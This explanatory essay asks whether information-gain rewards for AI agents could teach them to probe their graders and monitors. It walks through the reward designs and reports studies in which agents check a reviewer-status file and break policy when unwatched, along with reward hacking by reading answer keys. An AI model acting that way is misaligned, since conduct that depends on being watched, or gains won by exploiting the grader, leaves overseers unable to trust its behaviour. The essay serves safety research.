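# Whether training AI agents to seek information teaches them to probe their own training and oversight

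## What the claim says and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps. It issues a command or a search query, reads the result, and chooses its next move. Developers improve agents by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that go well. Some developers now add an information-gain reward, which the agent receives when an observation lowers its uncertainty about a chosen target variable, such as the right answer to a question or what a user wants. The information gain is the size of that drop in uncertainty, usually measured in bits. One bit is the amount learned from the result of a fair coin toss.

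The claim is that training AI agents to seek information may also teach them to investigate their own training and oversight. An agent in the habit of seeking information might learn oversight facts, meaning how its work is graded, who monitors it, and whether the session is training, a test or real use. No known experiment tests the whole claim, so each piece of evidence bears on one step of the argument.

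*Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (2023) raises a similar worry about introspective training, which rewards a model for accurate answers about itself. Such training gives the model an incentive to learn about itself and its environment, and the paper warns that this may make the model more likely to exploit flaws in its reward. It also notes that nobody had yet demonstrated the effect. One remedy it suggests is to train only on questions that seem unlikely to improve the model's understanding of its training process.

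### A bug, a test folder, a scoring script and a log

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug in a billing program, which calculates the wrong due date for invoices written on the last day of a month. The agent receives a bug report and a command line inside the repository, the folder that holds the project's code. The repository also holds a folder of tests, which are short programs that check whether the billing code gives the right dates. It also contains a scoring script, which runs after the agent submits its fix and turns the result into a number, and a logging configuration, a settings file that sets which of the agent's commands are recorded and who receives the record.

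The agent learned this kind of work through reinforcement learning, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as improving a model by rewarding desirable outputs and penalizing undesirable ones. The training changes the policy, which is the model's way of choosing its next action given everything it has read so far. An episode is one attempt at the task, from bug report to submitted fix. *A²TGPO* (2026), a method for training agents that use tools, follows the standard setup, in which the policy writes text at every turn and the environment returns an observation when that text is a tool call.

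Methods in this family run the same task several times and compare the attempts. Suppose the agent tries the invoice bug eight times and five of the fixes pass. Training then makes the actions in the five passing episodes somewhat more likely and the actions in the three failing ones less likely. If all eight attempts had earned the same reward, the policy would have learned nothing from the comparison, as *CIGPO* (2026), a paper on a related method, points out. This way of assigning credit is coarse, because if the agent happened to open the scoring script more often in the passing episodes than in the failing ones, it becomes more likely to open the script again, whether or not the script helped. Over thousands of tasks, such coincidences should mostly cancel out, leaving the actions that really tend to go with success.

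An outcome reward depends only on the final result, as in this example. Developers can combine it with an information-gain reward. *CIGPO* rewards information at each intermediate turn and the quality of the answer at the last one. The grader is whatever assigns the score. Here it is the scoring script, but it could also be another model or a person. A monitor checks the agent's conduct for signs of trouble and need not affect the score. In the repository, the monitor is a program that reads the log. Deployment is real use, where the same agent fixes bugs for customers, often with a monitor still running but no grader.

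The word "episode" can refer to two different spans of time. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a study of whether AI systems might feign good behavior during training, distinguishes the unit that developers call an episode from the period over which training actually gives the model an incentive to care about consequences. These can differ if, for example, the agent can leave notes for its next session and training credits what happens there. Looking at the scoring script in one session may then improve the agent's score only in the next.

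### Knowing, inferring and probing

An agent can come by an oversight fact in three quite different ways, and discussions of the subject often run them together.

The agent may already know, when it starts work on the invoice bug, that companies often score coding agents with hidden tests, because language models train on a great deal of text about machine learning, benchmarks and monitoring. Carlsmith separates this general knowledge from "self-locating" information about the model's own situation, namely that it is this model, in training at this company, on this reward signal. He expects advanced models to absorb huge quantities of general information and is a little less sure that they will absorb the self-locating sort.

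The agent may infer from the prompt, without opening anything, that it is probably being tested. For example, the bug report may read like an exercise and the company's name may sound invented.

An agent is probing only when it acts in order to find out about its training or oversight. For example, it might print the scoring script, read the logging configuration, or submit a fix it knows is wrong and watch for a reaction.

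Much of the published evidence concerns knowledge and inference. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. A model can metagame without taking any action, and its conclusions can be wrong. In one sample, a model reasons about whether hidden tests will run after it submits its answer, which is inference. They also report models searching the environment for a grader they assume exists, which is probing.

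The boundary between ordinary information-seeking and probing depends on the agent's purpose, which makes it hard to police. An agent that lists every file in the repository learns that a scoring script exists, but it may only have been looking for the billing code. Use of the test folder is even harder to classify, since any competent programmer would run the tests to see what fails. An observer sees the command and must infer the reason, either from the agent's written reasoning or by checking whether the agent still opens the file when the file is of no use.

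Researchers can study how agents seek information separately from what they already know. *MISR* (2024), a set of tests of how models reason about themselves, includes a task in which an agent must search a Linux environment for the answers to particular questions. In another task, the agent explores first and receives the questions only afterwards, and at the hardest level the prompt gives no extra information about the environment. Neither task is about oversight, but the second comes close to testing the general tendency to seek information that the claim assumes.

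A recent experiment comes much closer to the invoice example. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a repository full of type errors, mistakes that an automatic checker catches before the code runs, and asked it to commit a change. Company policy was to skip the checker for users on the free plan and to fix the errors for paying users. A small file in the workspace recorded whether a reviewer was watching the session, and the agent had to choose to open it to find out. When the researchers later changed the file's name, location or format, the trained agents still opened it in 99 to 100% of episodes. A comparison model that had learned what the file meant, but had not been given the other models' character traits, rarely looked. When the researchers put the same fact in the prompt, so that the agents didn't need to open the file, they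 acted on it in much the same way. How an agent uses a fact about oversight is therefore a separate question from how it learned that fact. The experiment is rather mild evidence of probing, because the policy document pointed to the file and earlier training had taught the model how to read it.

### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. The reward pays for reducing uncertainty.
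2. Oversight facts are uncertain to the agent, and the agent can discover them.
3. Training reinforces their discovery, either directly, because the discovery counts as information gain, or indirectly, because it raises some other reward.
4. The behavior carries over to places where nothing pays for it.
5. The result is an agent that actively learns its own situation.

Premise 1 is close to true by definition, but it doesn't specify what the uncertainty is about. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the target variable is the user's true goal. In *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026), it is the answer to a question. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the term more widely, to the state of the world and the parameters of the agent's own model. In the repository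 example, reading the logging configuration earns no reward if the target variable is the line of code that causes the wrong date, but it may earn as much as reading any other unread file if the target is the contents of the whole repository.

Premise 2 fails if the developers run the scoring script on a separate machine that no command can reach, or if the prompt already explains the scoring. It can also stop holding during training. If every episode uses the same script, the policy may learn its contents, and opening the script would then provide no new information.

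The two routes in premise 3 can merge. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of ways to assign credit to single steps, describes a method that rewards a step according to how much it raises the estimated probability of success. Running code that reveals a bug earns credit this way. Reading the scoring script would too, if it raised that estimate. But the indirect route does not always teach an agent to seek information. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) found that when a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on outcome rewards alone, its reward improved without any matching rise in the information it gathered. The model made such poor use of what it learned that better questions hardly raised its score. This gives developers a reason to reward information gathering separately, but it is also a reason to doubt that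 agents will learn to seek every useful fact about their oversight.

Premise 4 is about generalization, which we cannot determine from the definition of the reward. An agent that learned to search medical records thoroughly may or may not examine a logging configuration as thoroughly. Premise 5 is about how much the agent learns by probing, since a capable model will know or infer much about its situation before it opens a file.

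The claim also implies a comparison between agents trained with an information-gain reward and agents trained without one. An agent trained only on outcome rewards might open the scoring script too, because doing so helps it pass. Such cases support premise 2 and the indirect half of premise 3, but they do not show that an information-gain reward makes probing more frequent. Showing that would require training two otherwise identical agents, one with the extra reward and one without, and counting how often each probes.

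### How strong a conclusion

People who accept the argument may still have different conclusions in mind.

The weakest conclusion is that the agent probes when probing helps the task. For example, an agent is given a bug report that does not specify whether an invoice dated January 31 and payable in one month is due on February 28 or March 3. The agent opens the scoring script to see which date earns the point. It would not have opened the script if the report had specified the due date. This conclusion does not need premise 4, nor does it strictly need an information-gain reward.

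A stronger conclusion is that the agent probes by habit, even when the answer doesn't help it. For example, if the bug is a misspelled variable name and the error message gives the line number, the agent still prints the logging configuration before starting the fix, because training rewarded opening unfamiliar files. Such a habit adds a command or two to each task, so a penalty on long episodes might remove it.

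The strongest conclusion is that the agent values the knowledge for its own sake and will give something up to get it. With ten commands left, such an agent would use them to find out whether the invoices belong to real customers instead of fixing the bug. If one file were locked, it would try another way to find out, whereas an agent acting from habit alone would probably move on.

Carlsmith considers a similar case, in which a model trained as a scientific assistant ends up with the goal of following its curiosity, even where that conflicts with being honest and harmless. He thinks strict training makes such a goal fairly unlikely, because curiosity will sometimes lead the model away from helping the scientists and so reduce its reward. This reasoning is much weaker when training rewards curiosity itself, but it still holds for curiosity about anything outside the target variable. For example,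 an agent rewarded only for locating the bug wastes any command it uses to examine the logging configuration.

An agent may also probe because the answer serves some other goal, a case that none of these conclusions covers. The agents in the study by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues had the goal of helping as many users as possible over time. Information about the reviewer served that goal because a breach of policy could take them out of service. They were not rewarded for gaining information.

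### Why the answer matters

An agent that knows when it is being watched can behave well only at those times. Schoen and Nitishinskaya argue that if a model behaves well in deployment mainly because it believes it is monitored, it will do so only where it holds that belief. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected until after a model's public release.

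The type-error experiment and two companion tasks, one about sales and one about sensitive questions, indicate how large the effect can be. Every training episode was monitored, so "always comply" and "comply only when watched" earned the same reward. The gap between watched and unwatched compliance averaged 1 to 18 percentage points before this training, depending on the task, and 43 to 95 afterwards. The instilled traits were necessary for this, since the comparison model never settled into such a pattern. In some runs the gap shrank again as training went on.

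The researchers also tried removing every sign of whether anyone was watching. Agents built on the model Kimi K2.6 broke the type-checking policy in about 95% of episodes when the file recorded no reviewer, and in about half when the signs were removed. Agents built on another model, Qwen3.8-27B, almost always obeyed the sales policy when they couldn't find out whether anyone was watching, and mostly ignored it once they learned that nobody was.

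## How information-gain rewards work

Whether an information-gain reward could lead an agent to look into its own oversight depends on what the reward measures. The measure comes from information theory, which expresses uncertainty as a number, the entropy:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Here Y is the target variable, p(y) is the probability the agent assigns to the value y, and the sum runs over all possible values. Entropy is zero when the agent is certain of one value, and highest when it considers every value equally likely. With ten equally likely values, it is about 3.3 bits. Training code often uses natural logarithms, which changes only the unit.

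### Gaining one bit about a bug

Suppose the invoice bug must be in one of four places: the function that reads dates, the table of month lengths, the time-zone conversion, or the template that prints the invoice. If the agent considers the four equally likely, its uncertainty is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. It runs a test that uses only the date function and the month table, and the test fails. This rules out the other two places and leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so the agent has gained 1 bit. That is the realized information gain:

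realized gain = H(before the result) − H(after the result)

Expected information gain is a forecast that the agent can make before it runs the test. It averages the gains from all the possible results, weighted by how likely each result is:

expected gain = H(before) − Σ p(result) × H(after that result)

The test above has an expected gain of 1 bit, because a pass would also have ruled out two places. Testing the month table alone is a worse choice, with an expected gain of about 0.81 bits. It has a one-in-four chance of failing, which leaves one place and gains 2 bits, and a three-in-four chance of passing, which leaves three places and gains only about 0.42 bits.

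Expected gain is also called the mutual information between the result and the target variable. It is zero when the result is unrelated to the target, for example when the agent tests the login page. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* proves that the realized gains from any sequence of observations sum to the starting uncertainty minus the final uncertainty. An agent that starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about the bug can therefore gain at most 2 bits in total, however many tests it runs.

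### Negative gains and confident mistakes

Expected gain is never negative for an ideal reasoner, which updates its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, but a single result can still increase its uncertainty. If the agent is 90% sure that the bug is in the month table and a test rules that out, its uncertainty rises from about 0.6 bits to about 1.6 bits, even though it has learned something true.

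A language model is not an ideal reasoner, so its information gain can also be negative when a misleading web page leaves it more confused than it was before the search. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning* treats this negative gain as a useful penalty because it discourages the agent from making such searches.

An agent rewarded for reducing entropy can also be rewarded for becoming sure of something false. Suppose the agent misreads a test result and becomes 97% sure that the bug is in the invoice template, with 1% left for each of the other three places. Its entropy falls from 2 bits to about 0.24, which counts as a gain of almost 1.8 bits. But if the bug is in the month table, the probability the agent gives to the right answer has dropped from 25% to 1%.

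Most current methods for language models avoid this problem by measuring something slightly different, the change in the log-probability of the correct answer:

reward = log p(correct answer, after) − log p(correct answer, before)

In the misread test example, this comes to about −4.6 bits. In the original example, where the probability of the right location doubles from 25% to 50%, it comes to 1 bit, the same as the fall in entropy. For an ideal reasoner, the two measures are equal on average. However, developers must know the correct answer to compute this reward, and an observation that does not make that answer more likely earns nothing.

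### Earlier designs with open-ended targets

Researchers first studied information gain as a motive for exploring, with no particular question to answer. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) describes a theoretical agent whose only goal is to explore its world completely, without rewards from a teacher. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) distinguishes entropy-seeking agents, which try to receive observations they could not have predicted, from information-seeking agents, which try to find out which of the possible environments they are in.

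*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the two goals coincide in a world without randomness. Otherwise, noise distracts the entropy-seeking agent. Suppose one command in the billing repository prints a new random number every time it runs. An agent rewarded for unpredictable observations could run that command forever and learn nothing about the billing code. Agents rewarded for their own prediction errors have the same problem, since no agent can predict random numbers.

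Information gain was meant to avoid this. Orseau et al. (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, show that their information-seeking agent does not count noise as information. It also learns to predict the consequences of actions it never takes. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* explains the difference by splitting the uncertainty about the next observation, O, into two parts:

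H(O | h) = E[H(O | Z, h)] + I(O; Z | h)

Here h is the history so far and Z is the hidden state of the world. The first part is the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew that state. The second part is the information that the observation carries about the state, and an information-gain reward counts only this part. For the random-number command, nearly all the uncertainty is in the first part, whereas for an unread folder, the second part is large.

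Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, turned the idea into a practical reward for simulated robots. Their agent trains a neural network to predict how the environment responds to its actions, and keeps track of how uncertain it is about the network's parameters, θ. At each step, the agent receives

r′ = r + η × D[p(θ | history and new observation) ‖ p(θ | history)]

where r is the ordinary task reward. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the new observation moved the agent's beliefs about the parameters. The number η sets how strongly the reward favors exploring. Houthooft and colleagues tried this on tasks where the ordinary reward is rare. In one of them, a car earns a point only when it escapes from a valley. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their movements almost never reached the goal, and agents with the added reward did much better.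 The target variable in this design is the behavior of the whole environment, so anything whose behavior the agent can learn to predict may earn reward.

Active inference, a neuroscience theory of perception and action, includes a similar term. In this theory, an agent judges a plan partly by how well the likely outcomes match its preferences and partly by the plan's epistemic value, which is how much information the agent expects to gain about hidden states of the world.

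Rewards for learning the current state of the world have a problem that *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* calls "camping on a toy". Each throw of a fair die creates about 2.6 bits of new uncertainty, and looking at the die removes it, so an agent could keep earning reward just by throwing the die and looking at the result. The reward in VIME should be less vulnerable, because once the agent's model has learned that the die is fair, further throws hardly change the model's parameters. The review argues that the problem affects all information-based rewards and that changing the agent probably cannot solve it. It suggests limits in the environment instead, such as an energy supply that runs down with each action. A fixed target variable also helps. For example, the location of the invoice bug does not change between tests, so the agent cannot keep collecting reward for finding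 it.

### Rewarding each step toward a known answer

Current methods for language-model agents mostly have fixed targets. Their developers adopted information gain because a single final score gives only coarse credit to each step. In *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (IGPO), Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained agents to answer factual questions by searching the web.

1. The agent reasons, sends a search query and reads the results. This is one turn, and an episode has at most ten.
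2. After the agent has finished, the training code takes the transcript up to the end of each turn and adds the correct answer, as if the agent were about to give it. It then reads off how probable the model finds each token, a word or piece of a word, in that answer. The agent does not see the answer while it is searching.
3. Each search turn earns the rise in the average log-probability of those tokens since the previous turn. If the answer has become less likely, the reward is negative.
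4. The last turn, in which the agent gives its own answer, earns an outcome reward called F1, which measures how many words the agent's answer shares with the correct one.
5. The code rescales the search rewards and the outcome rewards separately across sixteen attempts at the same question. It then credits each turn with its own reward plus all the later rewards in that attempt, so a search that makes a later discovery possible also gets credit.

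The two kinds of reward worked best together. On seven sets of questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached an average F1 of 60.2 out of 100 with both rewards, compared with 51.9 for the outcome reward alone and 53.5 for information gain alone. For the 3-billion-parameter version, the scores were 48.9, 32.3 and 34.6, in the same order. The smaller model probably benefited more because it often failed all sixteen attempts at a question, and then only the information-gain reward could differ between attempts.

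Wang and colleagues take the good results from information gain alone as evidence that agents do not exploit this reward. That conclusion is rather broad for an experiment on web search, where the easiest way to make the correct answer more probable is usually to find a page that supports it, which also serves the task. The result is weaker evidence about environments that offer other ways to raise the probability.

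Other researchers have since varied the method. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same rise in likelihood to decide which half-finished searches to continue during training. In *TIPS*, Xie et al. measure the answer's likelihood with a separate teacher model. Their agent, also built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, scored 13.6% higher on F1 than one trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

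The reward in *TIPS* also uses potential-based shaping, which doesn't change which policy is best. In theory, this helps an agent learn faster without giving it a lasting reason to collect information beyond what the outcome reward already encourages. In practice, training stops well short of the best policy, so the agent may still pick up a habit of collecting extra information.

### Grouping answers by meaning

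IGPO measures the probability the model assigns to one particular wording of the answer. But a model may assign a high probability to "Einstein" and a low one to "He is Albert Einstein", even though they mean the same thing. InfoReasoner, the method in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning*, handles this by measuring uncertainty over meanings. The model writes several answers without the text it has retrieved, and several more with it. A second language model then checks which answers imply each other, and the training code groups those answers together. Adding up the probabilities in each group gives the model's probability for that meaning.

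The theory behind InfoReasoner defines information gain as the fall in entropy over these groups. But an agent rewarded for lowering entropy could become confident in a wrong answer, so training instead rewards the rise in the log-probability of the group that contains the correct answer. InfoReasoner therefore also requires developers to know the answer in advance.

One of the paper's examples shows how the value of a fact can depend on what else the agent knows. The question is which city the band behind the album *Love Bites* was formed in. One document identifies the band as Buzzcocks, and another shows that Buzzcocks formed in Bolton. The two documents together typically produced more information gain than the sum of their separate gains. A reward for single steps may therefore undervalue a fact that becomes useful only later.

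InfoReasoner multiplies the average information gain by a weight and adds it to the outcome reward. With a 3-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on seven question sets was 34.6% at a weight of 0.6 and 29.9% at a weight of zero. All five positive weights beat zero, but accuracy varied irregularly as the weight increased, falling to 30.4% at 0.8 and then rising to 32.0% at 1.0. The extra reward seems to help, though some of the improvement at 0.6 may be due to chance.

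### Asking the user or checking the world

Sometimes only the user has the missing information. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* adds a small second model, the clarifier, to an agent that does simulated customer service. After each action by the agent, the clarifier either asks the user a question or stays silent. Its reward has the same form as IGPO's, with the user's true goal in place of the correct answer. The reward for staying silent is zero, so the clarifier does better by asking only if the reply raises the estimated probability of the true goal.

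If the simulated user gave away the goal in reply to any vague question, the clarifier could exploit the information-gain reward by collecting it without learning to ask good questions. The researchers therefore trained the clarifier with a strict simulated user, which reveals details only when a question is specific and relevant.

The reward also has to subtract the earlier probability. On τ-bench, a benchmark of retail and airline service tasks, an agent completed 15.4% of tasks without a clarifier and 17.8% with the trained one. Success fell to 12.8% when the clarifier was trained on the final probability of the true goal alone. That version rewards the clarifier even when the goal was already obvious and the question added nothing.

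But asking the user is often the wrong move. A customer should not have to supply a ticket number that is already in the airline's database. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 19,022 steps from τ-bench and found that 89% of the missing information concerned the outside world and only 11% concerned the user. The paper's method, PROUR (September 2026), selects where to look before generating a question.

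First, a model proposes five interpretations of what the user wants and predicts the agent's next action under each of them. If the interpretations lead to different actions, the user's goal is unclear, and PROUR asks the user. If they lead to similar predictions but the next action is still uncertain under each, a fact about the world is probably missing, and PROUR checks the database or the company's policy. If neither kind of uncertainty is high, the agent simply acts. The two kinds add up to the total uncertainty about the next action:

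H(action) = disagreement between interpretations + average uncertainty within each interpretation

PROUR starts with the user's goal, because the right fact to look up may depend on what the user wants. For example, an agent cannot usefully check which flights are available until it knows what the customer means by a "later" flight.

A small query-writing model then composes the question, and the information-gain reward trains only this model. The reward is the rise in the log-probability of the user's true goal if the question goes to the user, or of the next action in a reference solution if it goes to the world. The component that answers questions about the world can only read, so the agent cannot change a booking by checking it.

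Agents with PROUR completed 28.2% of τ-bench tasks, compared with 17.4% for the same agent without it and 23.6% for the best earlier method. They also took an average of 21.3 steps instead of 28.9. About half of the improvement in task completion comes from the information-gain reward. When Li and colleagues used an untrained version of the query-writing model and kept the rest of the system, the agents completed 22.5% of tasks.

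### Rewarding feedback that changes the next action

Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, removed the need for a correct answer from the information-gain part of the reward. Their agents help users whose requests leave out important details, such as "book me a flight next week". Suppose the agent asks for the departure city, the user replies "Boston", and the agent then searches for flights from Boston. The training code computes how probable that search was, given the reply. It then replaces the reply with the words "No information found" and computes the probability of the same search again. The difference is the reward for having asked the question:

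reward = log p(next action, with the reply) − log p(next action, without the reply)

The code averages this difference over the tokens in the action. A reply that doesn't change what the agent does next earns no reward.

Kong and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, the average reward equals the mutual information between the reply and the next action. They also prove that an agent needs a minimum amount of this information to succeed. To always identify which of four equally likely things a user wants, an agent needs at least 2 bits in total, the same amount as in the bug example. Reaching the minimum does not guarantee success.

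InfoPO combines this reward with an outcome reward and adjusts the balance during training. Information gain counts for more when a group of attempts at the same task all score about the same. Early in training, every attempt got exactly the same score in 31% to 81% of groups, depending on the model and benchmark. As the scores begin to differ, the outcome reward becomes the main reward.

The researchers tested InfoPO on planning, programming and customer-service tasks. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average over thirteen task scores was 0.455, compared with 0.410 for the best competing training method and 0.267 for the untrained model. Without the outcome reward, InfoPO's average fell to 0.312. IGPO did much better when trained on information gain alone, probably because its reward uses the correct answer at every turn.

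InfoPO's reward is not tied to a correct answer, so it could in principle bring back the problem of noise. If a command prints a random code and the agent copies that code into its next command, the output has made the next command far more probable, and the turn earns a large reward. The gains are also not limited as they are with a fixed target, because every turn brings a new action to influence.

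Kong and colleagues looked for a related exploit, in which agents ask vague questions that draw long replies. Among the 10% of turns with the highest information reward, 59% asked about specific missing details and 12% were general, open questions. When the researchers removed the mechanism that adjusts the balance between the rewards, general questions became much more common and conversations grew longer. The information-gain reward on its own therefore encouraged some useless questions, which the outcome reward normally limited.

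The table compares the designs. The last column covers only the information-gain part of each reward, since an added outcome reward needs its own grader.

| Method | Target variable | Source of information | Correct answer needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking agent, Orseau et al. | Which possible environment is the real one | All observations | No |
| VIME, Houthooft and colleagues | How the environment responds to actions | Results of the agent's own actions | No |
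| Epistemic value in active inference | Hidden state of the world | All observations | No |
| IGPO, Wang and colleagues | Answer to a question | Web searches | Yes |
| InfoReasoner, *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* | Meaning of the answer to a question | Retrieved documents | Yes, for the reward used in training |
| Clarifier, *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* | User's true goal | User's replies | Yes, the true goal |
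| PROUR, Li and colleagues | User's true goal, or the next action in a reference solution | User's replies, or read-only checks of data and policy | Yes, the goal or the reference action |
| InfoPO, Kong and colleagues | Agent's own next action | Feedback from the user or environment | No |

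## Whether facts about graders and monitors earn information-gain reward

An information-gain reward depends only on what an agent learns about the target variable. Facts about graders and monitors can therefore earn reward directly only if the target includes them or they reveal something about it.

### The bug and the monitor

Suppose again that the invoice bug is equally likely to be in any of four places, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. The agent has not opened the logging configuration, which turns the monitor on or off. It considers both settings equally likely, which adds 1 bit. The setting is independent of the bug's location, so there are eight equally likely combinations, or 3 bits in total.

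If the target variable is the location of the bug, reading the logging configuration earns 0 bits, because all four places remain equally likely. If the target is the whole environment, reading it earns 1 bit, because the agent's uncertainty falls from 3 bits to 2. A test that rules out two of the four places earns the same amount. Once two such tests have located the bug, only the configuration can still earn information-gain reward.

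*Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* proves that, for an ideal reasoner, the expected gain is zero only when the observation is unrelated to the target. The monitor's setting is usually unrelated to the bug, but the scoring script is often related to it. If the script tests only the date function and the month table, the agent can infer that the bug is probably in one of them. If the agent is certain that it is, reading the script earns 1 bit even with the narrow target.

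| What the agent does | Target: the bug's location | Target: the bug's location and the monitor's setting |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a test that rules out two places | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Reads the logging configuration | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Reads a scoring script that tests only two places | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Reads an answer key that names the place | 2 bits | 2 bits |

Kong and colleagues' InfoPO fits neither column because it measures information gain about the agent's own next action. Suppose the agent has a 90% chance of running a slow, thorough set of tests when it knows the monitor is on, and a 90% chance of submitting its fix at once when it knows the monitor is off. Without the file, it is equally likely to do either. If we treat the next action as a single choice, reading the file earns about 0.53 bits on average. If the agent would do the same thing whatever the file contained, reading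 it earns nothing. This reward therefore encourages agents to check for a monitor mainly when their behavior already depends on being watched.

The configuration could also change the next action harmlessly, for example by naming another file that the agent then opens. Kong and colleagues checked whether their reward favors useful steps in customer-service tasks. Actions they labeled good changed the next action by 0.380 on average, compared with 0.017 for those they labeled meaningless. But their labels do not separate looking into oversight from other useful work.

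### When a narrow target rewards reading the answer key

Suppose the folder with the scoring script also contains the developers' fix as an answer key, and the fix changes one line in the month table. By opening it, the agent raises the probability it assigns to the right location from 25% to 100%. This earns the full 2 bits at once, whether the reward measures entropy or the log-probability of the correct answer. An agent can therefore earn reward by opening the grader's files even when the target is narrow.

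Reading the key and finding the bug with two good tests both earn 2 bits in total, but IGPO, the method of Wang and colleagues, can still favor reading the key. It compares each turn's reward with the average across all turns in the group of attempts. Suppose half the attempts read the key and the other half run two tests that earn 1 bit each. The average turn earns about 1.33 bits, so reading the key is 0.67 bits above the average and each test is 0.33 bits below it. If all the attempts end in the same correct fix, they get the same outcome reward, so training makes reading the key more likely and running the tests less likely. It would favor any other one-step solution in the same way, including an unusually clever test.

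Agents exploit flaws in rewards of this kind. *IG-Search* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) rewards each search according to how much the retrieved documents raise the probability of the correct answer, compared with random documents. It adds this reward to the words of the search query. Without an adjustment for query length, the model wrote unnecessarily long queries to collect more reward, and average accuracy on seven question sets was 40.8%, compared with 43.0% with the adjustment.

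Answers can also leak into an agent's search results. *IGPO* uses open web search, and somebody may have published the test questions with their answers. *Glasseek* (2026) describes search agents that found labeled answers in research papers while taking a test. These cases show that search agents can find leaked answers, but not that an information-gain reward taught them to look for them. An IGPO-style reward would be the same for finding such a paper as for finding an encyclopedia article that makes the same answer equally probable.

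The most direct way to prevent this is to limit what the agent can read. In *CIGPO*, the agent chooses among documents the developer indexed in advance. Liang and colleagues use a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018. Neither collection gives the agent a way to open the grader's files. Limiting access is harder for a coding agent, which needs to read widely in a repository, but developers can keep the answer key and scoring script on another machine.

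Developers can also test for leaks. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) studies a small reasoning model that can query a tool. To test whether the tool was giving away answers, the researchers gave another model 692 of the tool's replies to 98 hard problems and had it answer without reasoning first. Its accuracy rose only from 10.20% to 12.16%, so leaked answers were probably not the main reason the tool helped. However, a small average rise doesn't rule out that a few replies contained the complete answer.

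Another option is to penalize suspicious jumps in the probability of the correct answer. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) trains a model to rewrite questions so that a second model can solve them more easily. The rewriting model could cheat by putting the answer into the question. A judge model therefore measures how predictable the correct answer is before and after the rewrite, and the rewriting model loses reward if the answer has become much more predictable. The same jump would earn an information-gain reward. The penalty and the reward would be difficult to combine for a coding agent, because a decisive test and a leaked answer can raise the probability by the same amount.

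Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Free*, prevent shortcuts when they create the tasks. They train a model to write questions that can only be answered by combining several documents. An earlier method often failed at this: in their reproductions of it, the model wrote more than 80% of the supposedly multi-step questions without searching at all. Their own reward compares the log-probability of the correct answer under two conditions:

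gain = log p(answer, with all the documents) − highest log p(answer, with any one shortcut)

The shortcuts include having no documents, only the results of a single search, or any one of the documents alone. The model earns information-gain reward only if the full set of documents beats every shortcut, so it earns none if the question gives away the answer.

This formula would not work as the reward for a coding agent. If the answer key counted as a shortcut, no test could provide more information than it, so honest work would earn nothing either. But developers could use the same comparison to screen training tasks and remove any repository in which one file makes the answer nearly certain. They would then have to check the rejected repositories by hand, since an ordinary error message may also show where a bug is.

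### Facts that stay the same in every episode

The strongest objection to the direct route is that many oversight facts never change during training. If the monitor is on in every episode, the agent should soon expect it to be on. An agent that is already 90% confident about a yes-or-no fact can expect to gain only about 0.47 bits by checking it, and at 99% confidence only about 0.08. An ideal learner with no initial opinion about how often the monitor is on would be 90% confident after eight episodes and 99% confident after 98. Training usually runs for many more episodes, so reading the configuration would soon earn almost no reward.

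The capable models that developers start with may not begin at 50%. A model that has read a lot about coding benchmarks may already be 90% sure that hidden tests will score its work, so confirming this would earn less than half a bit even in the first episode.

*IG-Search* describes a model that searched for the capital of France even though it already knew the answer. The results raised the natural log-probability of "Paris" by only 0.13. Liang and colleagues set all gains smaller than 0.5 to zero, so the search earned no information-gain reward. On simple questions, where one search was enough, their trained agent averaged 1.3 searches, compared with 2.0 for an agent trained without this reward. On questions that required several steps, the two agents searched about equally often. This supports the objection, since the agent seems to have learned when further searching was pointless.

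But the objection depends on the agent remembering what it found in earlier episodes. A language model usually starts each episode without a record of the previous ones, so any memory has to come from changes to its parameters. Wang and colleagues and Kong and colleagues train their models only on text the models write, not on text that tools return, so their methods would not directly train an agent to predict the contents of the logging configuration. The agent could still learn the setting indirectly, for example if successful attempts often included the written thought "the monitor is on". This would probably take longer than calculated for an ideal learner.

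The objection also depends on whose uncertainty the reward measures. *CIGPO* measures information gain with a frozen copy of the original model, partly to stop the reward from drifting as the agent learns. The frozen copy does not learn between episodes. If a method like this included the monitor's setting in its target, reading the configuration would earn as much reward in the last episode as in the first, even though the agent would already know the setting by then.

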